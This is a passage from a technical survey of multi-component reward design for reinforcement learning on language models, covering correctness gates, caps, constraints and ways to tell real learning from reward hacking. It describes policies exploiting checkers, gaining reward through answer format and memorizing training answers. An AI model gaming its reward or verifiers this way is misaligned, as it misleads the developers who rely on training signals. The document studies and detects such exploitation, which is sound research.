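With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the untrained model's accuracy, which no ungated run had exceeded. With GRPO, it raised AIME accuracy by 3.1 points but did not change the average. Lowering the length weight to 0.25 without the gate had given GRPO the same AIME accuracy as the gate, 53.3%, with only 4.9% of responses over the limit, so a smaller weight worked better for GRPO. For GDPO, the same small weight had given 54.7%, three points lower than with the gate. These are single reported figures on a 30-problem test,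 so the three-point difference could be partly luck.

More responses exceed the limit because the gate removes the pressure to be short from wrong answers, and 42% of the gated GDPO model's AIME answers were wrong. A developer who wants to save computing time on wrong answers as well as correct ones should keep some ungated length pressure.

The gate also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25, violations rose steadily on both AIME and the easier MATH benchmark, for both training methods. Under GRPO, this is probably partly because groups with no correct answer contribute nothing with the gate, whereas without it they trained length at full strength whatever its weight. In groups where every answer is correct, GRPO's normalization still cancels the weight.

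### Correct answers that fall below the average

A gate ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but GRPO compares each response with its group's average, and a correct answer can fall below that. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, a report on models built by a single researcher, works out when this happens. Vollmer's reward gives 1 to a correct response no longer than the median correct response in its group, 0.5 to a longer correct one, and 0 to a wrong one. If a share p of the group is correct and half of those responses are short, the average reward is 0.75p. A long correct answer scores below the average when

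$$0.5 < 0.75\,p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

With 12 correct responses out of 16, the average reward is 0.5625, so training makes all six of the longer correct solutions, which score 0.5, less likely. Liu and colleagues' gated reward gives 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0.5, so long correct answers fall below average at the same threshold of correct responses. That threshold drops as the policy's answers get shorter. If nine tenths of the correct answers are short, the long ones score below average once 53% of the group is correct.

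Vollmer saw accuracy fall as the problems became easy for the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 43.9% at step 40 to 34.3% at step 78. On a 2026 mathematics contest, it fell from 42.4% (14 of 33 problems) at step 50 to 24.2% (8 of 33). By step 78, the average pass rate had risen above 56.7%, so many groups were above the threshold. The length budget had also shrunk to 1,240 tokens by then, and no run separates the two causes.

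The proposed repair replaces any negative advantage on a correct response with zero. Short correct responses are still rewarded, and wrong ones are still penalized. Vollmer used it for three later models trained on other kinds of task but never retrained the model that had declined, so the repair hasn't been tested directly. It also changes what training optimizes. Making long correct answers less likely raises the stated reward if the policy can replace them with short correct ones. The damage comes when the policy also shortens its reasoning on problems that need more of it.

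The same arithmetic affects gates on reasoning steps. *StructReward* (2026) trains models that handle images and text with

$$R = 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.75\,r_{\text{correct}}\,r_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,r_{\text{consistent}})$$

where r_steps measures agreement with a reference solution. A well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.10, so matching the reference steps can't make up for a wrong result. A correct answer earns 1.21 if it follows the reference fully and 0.35 if it takes a completely different route. In a group where four responses follow the reference, one finds another route and 11 are wrong but well formatted, the average is 0.39. Training would then discourage the original solution even though only five of the 16 responses are correct.

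### A gate that opens gradually

Verma repaired the search agent, whose accuracy had fallen while it collected points for good searching, with a gate that opens by degrees:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\times\text{aux}$$

F₁ is still the answer's overlap with the reference, σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and aux stands for the other four terms of the old reward. The table gives Verma's gate values and adds totals for an agent whose search behaviour is worth 0.5.

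| F₁ | Gate | Total under the plain sum | Total with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

Under the plain sum, a completely wrong answer with good search behaviour gets the same reward as a half-right answer with none, but with the gate the wrong answer gets no reward.

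Verma gives two reasons for preferring this to a gate that is either open or shut. The first is that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable, but this is a weak argument because the policy gradient scales its updates by the reward without differentiating it. The second reason is better. An almost correct answer grounded in the retrieved text gets slightly more reward than an almost correct guess, so the agent gets some credit for searching before its answers are fully correct. The exact curve probably matters little. For F₁ between 0 and 1, the gate is between 0.50 and 0.73 times F₁, so multiplying aux by a fraction of F₁ would do nearly the same thing.

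The gate shuts off penalties as well as bonuses, so an agent that is going to fail loses no reward for a dozen useless searches or a malformed command. A developer who wants to limit these on every question could gate only the grounding reward and leave the penalties ungated.

The ablations in Verma's book support a weaker claim than its statement that "reward hacking dies" once correctness gates the behavioural rewards. An ungated run survived, although it declined and did worse than the gated one. A run on F₁ alone searched excessively and collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Verma credits the extra reward components with preventing the collapse, and the gate with improving the quality of training. A gated run without the technique that keeps the agent's outputs varied also became erratic, so the gate was not enough by itself.

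The tests of single components are less complete. The run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty near step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started. Verma marks the conclusions from these tests as partial or pending.

It is also unclear how much the gate improved accuracy, though it is a reasonable explanation for part of the recovery. Verma chose early checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points. Two later evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not explained the difference.

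### Multiplying instead of adding

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, extend the idea to rewards that aren't pass or fail. They multiply the whole task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\tilde R = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the group's average length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.5, a response of average length keeps 67% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 50%. Shortening a response raises its reward more when its task reward is higher, and not at all when its task reward is zero.

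They compared this with two published length penalties that apply only to correct answers. The table shows accuracy and average response length after 800 training steps.

| Training reward | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Gated penalty past 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Gated penalty past 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
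| Gated penalty relative to the group, weight 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Gated penalty relative to the group, weight 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplied reward | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

Gating on correctness didn't protect accuracy here. The fixed limits lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points on the harder test, and the relative penalties lowered it by 11 to 27 points on the easier one. These are surprisingly large drops for a weight of 0.01. GRPO's cancellation of the weight in all-correct groups, which are most common on easy problems, may explain part of the loss. It can't explain all of it, because the multiplied reward also leaves length as the only difference in such groups, and it did fine.

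Another safeguard in their method may explain this. Li and colleagues calibrate α so that the penalty doesn't overturn the positive advantage of a typical high-quality response, which is the problem Vollmer ran into. They don't require this of every good response, which would be impossible in a group where all the responses are good, because the advantages average zero.

They overstate the limits of ordinary gates when they argue that these work only with pass-or-fail rewards. The gate formula above accepts a threshold on any score, and Verma's gate uses a graded one. A hard threshold on a graded score has a drawback, though, because a response just above it gets the same bonus as an excellent one.

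### When the gate stays shut

If 0.1% of a policy's responses are correct, 98% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer. Under a hard gate on correctness, every response in those groups scores zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. An ungated sum would still teach format or brevity, though not correctness.

The effect of postponing a gated component depends on what that component rewards. Brevity competes with correctness on hard problems, so postponing it is harmless or even useful. Searching before answering is a step towards correctness, and withholding credit for it until the answer is right may remove the only signal that would have taught the model to answer correctly. A gate does the most harm when it applies to a format that the checker needs. If the checker counts an untagged answer as wrong, and the format reward requires a correct answer, then a model that solves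 the problem without tags gets neither reward. For this reason, Mistral's *Magistral* reverses the gate and rewards correctness only when the format is right.

Verma warns that the gate may stay shut and suggests supervised training first, partial credit or a curriculum of easier tasks. The search agent avoided this problem because F₁ gives partial credit, and enough answers overlapped with the reference to keep the gate slightly open. In their coding runs, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed but gave the length point only when a program passed all of them. On Codeforces problems, average pass rates rose from 46.5% to 68.1% with GRPO and 71.2% with GDPO, while the share of responses over the length limit fell from 82.8% to about 18%. They ran no ungated version, so the results show that this design can train a model but not whether it works better than a sum.

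Partial credit lets a policy earn reward for wrong answers, and developers usually limit it. In Wang and Zhang's maths reward, a judge gives a wrong solution between 0 and 0.5 for how promising its approach is, which is capped below the 1 point for a correct answer. Even with this cap, a wrong answer can earn a higher total than a correct one. A wrong answer with the full 0.5 can add 0.3 for format and 0.1 for following its own analysis, for a total of 0.9. A correct answer that misses both of those and exceeds the limit on early calculation by two points earns 0.8. Their ablations add the other components one at a time but never remove the partial credit, so its contribution is unknown.

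Developers can also train in stages. Razin and colleagues' brief supervised phase used 1% of the labelled examples, which shows that a little preparation may be enough to get some correct answers. *Train Long, Think Short* changes the length target on a schedule, so the model can learn to solve the problems before it is pushed to be brief.

Staging doesn't fix a bad check, and a gate makes the check's errors do more damage. If a string match rejects 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2, the response loses its length point as well as its correctness point. If a policy finds outputs that fool the checker, such as the lists of labels in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, those outputs can also earn points from every other component. So the gate should depend on the most reliable check available, and a learned judge is a poor choice where a test suite would do.

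### Caps and diminishing returns

A cap limits how much a policy can gain from a component without making that gain depend on anything else. If the grounding score stops counting above 0.6, the agent has no reason to copy more retrieved text once it reaches 0.6. Below the cap, it can still trade correctness for grounding as before. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists bounding and reshaping rewards among the current ways to stop strong optimization from exploiting small errors.

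A concave transform does this gradually, so that each further gain in a score is worth less. The standard example is from 2024. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked with reward models trained on pairs of responses, where the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer one response to the other. They replaced each score r with

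$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where r_ref is the score of a response that is good enough. For harmlessness they used a stock refusal. For helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of 64 responses from the starting model. Well below the reference, u rises almost one for one with r. Above it, u flattens out.

Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. In their setting, which also penalizes drift from the starting model, training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. With the transform, the factor is 1.01. A reward model can hardly distinguish two responses that good, so training on the raw scores would optimize the policy for noise.

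The transform also changes which responses score highest when the rewards are summed. For example, a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same raw total as one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. After the transform, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the uneven one. The transformed sum can therefore select a cautious partial answer that no set of weights on the raw scores would pick. Reading the product as the probability of beating the reference on both properties assumes that the two judgements are independent for a given response.

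The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model and the PPO algorithm. A separate evaluator rated models trained on the transformed sum above those trained on the raw sum at every strength of the drift penalty. The models trained on the raw sum usually lost on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

GRPO could undo much of this. If a group's responses all score well above the reference, the transform shrinks their differences to almost nothing, but dividing that component by its own standard deviation restores them to full size. A hard cap is less affected by normalization, because responses above it tie exactly and a component with no spread adds nothing to the advantage. Adding the components before normalizing also helps, as long as another component varies within the group.

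### Constraints that set their own weights

Sometimes a developer knows the required level of a component but not the right price for it. A constraint states the level directly, for example that at least 99% of responses must be safe, and training finds a weight that achieves it. Researchers call this learned weight a Lagrange multiplier. If v is the component's current average and θ is the required level, each update sets

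$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\theta - v)\big)$$

where η controls the speed. With η = 0.5, a target of 0.99 and a current average of 0.95, the multiplier rises by 0.02 per update. Once the average passes 0.99, the multiplier starts to fall, which frees the policy to work on the main reward.

In the example with careful and brief answers, suppose the developer wants the shortest responses that are still 60% correct. With length as the main reward and a multiplier μ on correctness, the two styles tie at μ = 4. When μ is below 4, the policy answers briefly and accuracy is 50%, so μ rises. When μ is above 4, the policy answers carefully and accuracy is 70%, so μ falls. The policy can average 60% over time, whereas no fixed weight makes 60% the unique best result. But the policy may reach that average by swinging between the two styles, and the last saved model could be either one.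 The usual convergence proofs cover the average over training, not the final policy, and they assume a much simpler problem than training a neural network.

Two methods from 2023 applied constraints to language models. Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF maximized helpfulness while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop a component of the reward from rising too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two scores. One measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured how well the intent matched. As either score rose, an average of other text-quality measures improved up to a turning point, which the researchers call the proxy point, and then fell. Because the scores were correlated, the best pair of limits differed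 from the two proxy points found separately.

One version of their method keeps the policy close to its starting point while holding each component exactly at its proxy point. Its multipliers can become negative, so a component that overshoots reduces the total reward. This addresses exploitation more directly than a weight or a gate, because it treats a very high score as a possible sign of exploitation. However, someone has to find the turning points using a trusted measure outside the reward, either through several training runs or by searching during one run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes the method as a baseline, with a single learned reward model. It runs unconstrained training several times and uses the most conservative turning point.

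*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adapts learned multipliers to GRPO and finds that they work better when the code normalizes each component before adding. It attributes this to the standard deviation of the summed reward, which changes whenever any multiplier changes. Within a group, though, dividing every component by the same number doesn't change the ratio between them. A simpler explanation seems to be that violations are rare, so their component has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it increases the effect of the same multiplier.

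Their driving experiment compares weights, a gate and constraints directly. A 3-billion-parameter model planned routes, which were scored on a benchmark. The score drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. The gated version used this score as its training reward, while the constrained versions required 99% compliance with the first three rules.

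| Training reward | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | In drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Equal weights, normalizing first | 0.490 | 0.370 | 66.1% |
| Weight of 0.8 on drivable area, normalizing first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Hard gate | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| Constraints, adding first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constraints, normalizing first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |

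The gated model scored lower on the benchmark after training than before, even though the benchmark score was its reward. Girgis and colleagues say the gate destroys the learning signal whenever the car breaks a rule. This can't be the full explanation, because the starting model already followed each rule in most scenes. In groups where every plan is legal, only progress and comfort differ, and GRPO would amplify those differences. Progress did rise, along with collisions. But PPO, which doesn't normalize by group, also ended below the starting model on the same gated reward, so the cause is still unclear.

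On grade-school maths, they made brevity the main reward and turned correctness, format and whole-number answers into constraints. Correctness was higher than with GDPO at all three model sizes: 71.2% against 62.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 80.2% against 77.0% at 3 billion, and 88.7% against 76.8% at 7 billion. The comparison is most convincing for the smallest model, because its responses were about as long as GDPO's. At 7 billion parameters, the constrained model's responses were twice as long as GDPO's, 257 tokens against 127, so a heavier correctness weight in GDPO might have closed much of the gap.

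A gate acts on each response, whereas a constraint governs an average, so 99% compliance still permits one violation in a hundred and doesn't determine which response it will be. Constraints also need a target that the policy can reach. None of the driving models reached the 99% target for staying in the drivable area. When the components were added first, the multiplier for that rule rose nearly to its maximum and the weight on the main reward fell towards zero, but the car still missed the target.

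## What does a component's training curve show?

Plotting each component separately shows which ones account for a rise in total reward, because the average total is the weighted sum of the component averages.

Take an invented run with three components, each with weight 1.

| Component | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.40 | 0.98 | +0.58 |
| Length | 0.30 | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| Correctness | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
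| Total | 0.95 | 2.05 | +1.10 |

The total reward more than doubled, even though a decline in correctness lowered it by 0.03. A developer who watched only the total would probably have missed this decline even with a much larger weight on correctness. If the policy had behaved the same way, the total would have risen at any correctness weight below about 38.

This accounting doesn't explain why correctness fell. It might have fallen without the length component too, or the problems might have changed. If later batches were harder, or the training code dropped problems that the policy always solved, average correctness could fall while the policy improved. Testing saved versions of the model on one fixed set of prompts rules out a change in the problems as the cause.

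Gating one component on another makes their separate curves harder to interpret. Suppose a short answer earns a length reward of 1 only if it is correct, and 40% of correct answers are short throughout the run. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, the average length reward rises from 0.20 to 0.24, even though correct answers are no more likely to be short.

### Code that parses but fails its tests

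Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (*Beyond Execution*, 2026) found this kind of split in code generation. They trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which write a program by filling in masked text over many steps instead of from left to right. The format score is 1 if software can extract any code from the response, and the syntax score is 1 if that code parses. A static checker looks for defects such as undefined names without running the program. A similarity score compares the program with a reference solution, and the test score is the share of unit tests it passes.

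In a DiffuCoder run with ten rollouts per problem, the format score quickly approached 1, while the test score stayed near zero. Ouyang and colleagues then compared six rewards, ranging from tests alone to all five components. Format and syntax scores rose fast and levelled off wherever the reward included them, while the test score stayed low and noisy. Each richer reward also had a higher total, partly because a component that nearly every response passes adds almost its full weight. Totals from runs with different components therefore aren't comparable.

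In these curves, the easily earned reward components look useless or harmful, but the benchmark results are less clear-cut. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems, and LiveCodeBench is a harder one.

| Training reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | DiffuCoder: LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | Dream-Coder: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
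| Format only | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax only | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking only | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Format and tests | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| All five | 53.9 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 11.1 |

DiffuCoder scored 11 points higher on HumanEval after training on format alone than after training on tests, and higher still after training on static checking. On LiveCodeBench, every composite reward lowered DiffuCoder's score relative to training on tests alone but raised Dream-Coder's.

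I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from these differences. Each row comes from one training run with one random seed. DiffuCoder also scores lower on HumanEval with the format and test rewards together than with either alone, which is hard to explain except as noise or instability. A problem counts as solved only if all three sampled programs pass, so a reward that makes the model more consistent can raise the score without helping it solve any new problems.

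The comparison also lacks the models' scores before reinforcement learning. The format score saturates quickly, so the format-only model may have stayed close to where it started. In that case, the 11-point gap would mean that training on a sparse, noisy test reward damaged DiffuCoder. The training curves can't distinguish this from a real benefit of the format reward.

### What an average leaves out

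A component's average can stay the same while its worst cases get much worse. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with GRPO, the mean length score stayed near its maximum until the end of training, but the longest response in each batch began to grow sharply after about 400 steps. Under GDPO, the longest response kept getting shorter.

The mean doesn't show this for two reasons. First, each step used 8,192 responses (512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, if the stated batch size counts prompts), so forty could exceed the limit and the average would still be 0.995. Second, the length score is all or nothing, so a response of 7,900 tokens scores the same as one of 4,001. The maximum is too sensitive, since a single very long response can set it. Liu and colleagues take the rising maximum as a sign that violations increased, but a count of violations or the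 99th percentile of length would show that more directly.

Averages also don't show the overlap between two components, which can change during training. Here are 100 responses from an invented policy at two points in training.

| | Early: short | Early: long | Later: short | Later: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

At both points, 60 responses are correct and 60 are short, so both curves are flat and the average total stays at 1.2. Early on, 50 of the 60 short responses are correct. Later, only 20 are, but every long response is correct. The policy may have learned to give up quickly on problems it can't solve, which could be sensible, or it may be guessing on problems it used to reason through.

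If two pass-or-fail components have averages a and b, the share of responses that pass both is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. In this example, the range is 20% to 60%. If format averages 98% and correctness averages 22%, the range is only 20% to 22%, so a nearly saturated component leaves little room for a hidden change of this kind.

For two components with weight 1, a developer can recover the overlap from the spread of the total:

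$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Var}(r_1) - \mathrm{Var}(r_2)}{2}$$

In the example, the standard deviation of the total falls from 0.87 to 0.40 while both averages stay the same. The formula works only if all three variances are computed over the same responses, but many logs record the average spread within groups instead. With three or more components, the formula gives only the sum of the covariances, so saving every rollout's scores is simpler.

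### Answers that become readable

A correctness curve can rise because the checker has become able to read the answers. Write q for the share of responses in which the checker finds an answer and u for the share of those answers that are right. Measured accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = q \times u$$

and learning the format raises q even if the model solves no more problems.

Most of a measured gain in accuracy can come from learning the answer format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps on grade-school maths, with a reward that required the answer after four hash signs. Under strict scoring, which read only the answer after the hash signs, accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. Under lenient scoring, which used the last number in the response when there was no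 marked answer, accuracy rose by only 4.6 points, from about 71%. By the lenient measure, about 93% of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in the expected place. Rewording the prompt alone raised the untrained model's strict score to 54.4%.

The same ambiguity affects the invented run at the start of this section. Suppose its checker can read only correctly formatted answers. At the start, 60% of the responses were unreadable. Any number of those may have been right, so true accuracy was between 25% and 85%. At the end, only 2% were unreadable, and true accuracy was between 22% and 24%. The small dip in the correctness curve could reflect a fall in true accuracy of anywhere from 1 to 63 points.

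Some of the improvement in such runs is real. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, continued training another small Qwen model for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau. Compared with the untrained model, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 10.8% to 98.3%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The percentages fit a test of 120 problems, so by the lenient measure the model learned to solve about 13 more.

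Du and colleagues also tested whether a change in formatting alone could produce the early gains. They identified patterns in the model's internal activity that training had strengthened, most of them active on things like line breaks and answer delimiters. Adding those patterns to the untrained model raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% the model reached after its first, shorter training run.

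The timing of the two curves gives a rough indication of whether accuracy improved only because answers became easier to read. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), test accuracy rose and fell with the number of boxed answers. But on three benchmarks, accuracy kept improving after that number had levelled off at a high value, and readability can't easily explain that later improvement.

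Measured gains on benchmarks outside the training domain can also come mostly from answer format. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested four pairs of published 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained on maths, on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points when answers were read by programs copied from public code. It was 4.0 points on the same outputs when a single program accepted answers either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Answer format accounted for 82% of the measured gain, or 77% when language models read the responses instead.

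That share varies between models. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, plus or minus roughly 20 points. The base model in that pair already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu's study also used its own prompts, so the 82% doesn't apply to the gains the models' developers published.

### Gains from rewards that never check the answer

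If format matters this much, a reward for format alone should raise measured accuracy. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained several models on maths without reference answers. One reward depended only on whether the mathematical formatting was valid. Another added a length score that peaked at half the maximum length and could increase the reward only if the format was right. The table shows average accuracy on three maths benchmarks. The last column, calculated from these averages, divides the format-only gain by the gain from rewarding correct answers.

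| Model | Untrained | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length | Format-only share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen-Math 7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
| Qwen-Math 72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| Mistral 7B variant | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

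For the first 15 steps or so, the 7B Qwen model's accuracy improved as fast with the format reward alone as with the correctness reward. After that, the format-only run barely improved. A developer looking at accuracy during those steps couldn't have told which reward the model was getting.

Xin and colleagues say that training on format and length together achieves more than 90% of the performance of correctness training. That figure is a ratio of final scores, so it includes what the model could already do before training. The ratio of gains from training is 85% for Llama and 78% for the largest Qwen model. The apparent win for format and length on the 7B Qwen model is fragile, since more than half of it comes from solving two extra problems on a 30-problem test.

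Even an uninformative reward can raise accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable reward checks, describes a 2025 experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. According to Lyu, a format reward for producing a boxed answer raised it by 13.8 points in the same study. Since random rewards raised accuracy by more than that, it is risky to credit all 13.8 points to the format component.

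Later studies disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the training algorithm's limits on each update amplify habits the model already has. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. It could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that much of the gain came from recovering from an unsuitable prompt template, since the untrained model did about as well with no template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

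Format probably explains some of the remaining improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found only a marginal improvement on a newer benchmark with less risk of contamination, and performance improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Models other than Qwen can also show these gains, although early tests on Llama and OLMo2 models suggested otherwise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer. Held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The paper's explanation is that training drew out what the starting model could already nearly do.

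### Telling learning from exploitation

The check that takes the least compute is to score saved responses again with a different reader. It needs no new training, and Lyu ran it on an ordinary processor. The second reader can also be wrong. On one set of identical outputs, four readers gave training gains of 30.6, 9.8, 1.0 and −1.8 points. The reader behind the 9.8 figure had missed some of the base model's answers, so even that gain was too high. Agreement among several readers is better evidence than a single reader's score, but none of them can detect a right answer reached by invented reasoning.

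A held-out measure tests the intended goal directly, but it requires fresh problems with trusted answers and regular evaluation runs. With 500 problems, the margin of error is about four points, too wide to confirm a three-point fall. It can also miss exploitation that occurs only on the training prompts. In one run by Du and colleagues, training responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the answer. The reward still required the right number, so the model had presumably memorized many of the answers. On held-out problems, the same model wrote solutions of normal length.

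A model's score on a held-out test can also fall because of a formatting habit rather than lost ability. Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to box its answers, then asked for answers after hash signs. The share of responses that complied, initially 95%, fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs. On a harder maths test, one of these models lost 10.4 points when only answers in the requested format counted, but gained 0.8 when either format counted. The model had become worse at following the formatting request, which matters for software that depends on the format, but its maths ability showed no clear change.

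Measuring correctness conditional on each component takes almost no extra work if the developer has saved the scores of individual rollouts. It would reveal the change in the 100-response example, where accuracy among short responses fell from 83% to 33%. But it can also raise false alarms. Suppose a policy gets 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones right. If it first gives short answers only to easy problems and later gives them to equal numbers of easy and hard ones, accuracy among short responses falls from 90% to 55%, even though its accuracy on each kind of problem hasn't changed. Comparing short and long responses to the same prompt avoids most of these false alarms.

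Retraining without a component is the strongest test of whether that component caused a change, but it also takes the most compute. With three components, leaving out one at a time and training each version three times takes 12 runs, including those with the full reward. When Chang and colleagues stopped requiring the hash signs but still rewarded correct answers, the small Qwen model's strict gain fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points, averaged over three runs. This shows that the strict gain depended on the format requirement. The drop doesn't measure a change in ability, because a model that isn't rewarded for using the hash signs again writes answers that are hard for the strict reader to parse. Removing a component also changes the effective weights of the others, especially when the code normalizes their sum.

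Training on the suspect component alone is a variant that takes fewer resources. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards a model for confidence in its own answers and uses a format-only run to test whether the benefit comes only from formatting. The confidence reward usually did better, but in some cases the two were about equal or the format reward did slightly better. Given the results with random rewards, a random-reward run would be useful in this kind of comparison too.

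Human readers can notice things that no program was written to detect. Chang and colleagues had two independent annotators judge 625 responses from three experiments without knowing which model had written them. The annotators' judgements put the small Qwen model's gain in correct answers at 2 to 5 points, with a 95% interval from −27 to +30. The sample was too small to show whether the model had improved at all, but it did show that the strict score had overstated the gain by at least 34 points.

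Finding an exploit takes less reading than measuring ability, because one clear example is enough to justify a closer look. But if 2% of the top-scoring rollouts contain the exploit, a person who reads 50 of them has a 36% chance of missing it. Reading 150 lowers that chance to 5%.

Which rollouts someone reads matters as much as how many. Under the plain sum that Verma first used for the search agent, the rollouts with the highest totals would have been mostly good, because a right answer still added to the score. A reader would have found the problem sooner by starting with the wrong answers among the responses with the highest grounding scores.

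## Do component curves give early warning of exploitation?

A person who reads rollouts can find an exploit once the policy is using it. An early warning has to come sooner, while the developer can still stop the run, repair the reward and restart from a saved model that behaves well. If exploitation becomes established at step t_onset and the alarm sounds at step t_alarm, the lead time is

$$L = t_{\text{onset}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

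A positive lead time can still be too short. If the developer checks every 25 steps, a signal that crosses its threshold 40 steps before onset may go unnoticed for nearly 25 steps, leaving about 15 to investigate.

The alarm also has to avoid going off in healthy runs. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of at least one. Checks on the same run aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a developer who watches five curves for hundreds of steps will still see many suspicious dips.

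An alarm is less reliable when exploitation is rare. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors for video games, simulated robots and other traditional tasks. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the exploitation. If a fifth of those episodes involved exploitation, the detectors flagged about 6% of the healthy ones. At that rate, if only 2% of episodes involved exploitation, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Two of the six detectors compare the training reward with the true objective, which a developer training a language model usually can't measure at every step.

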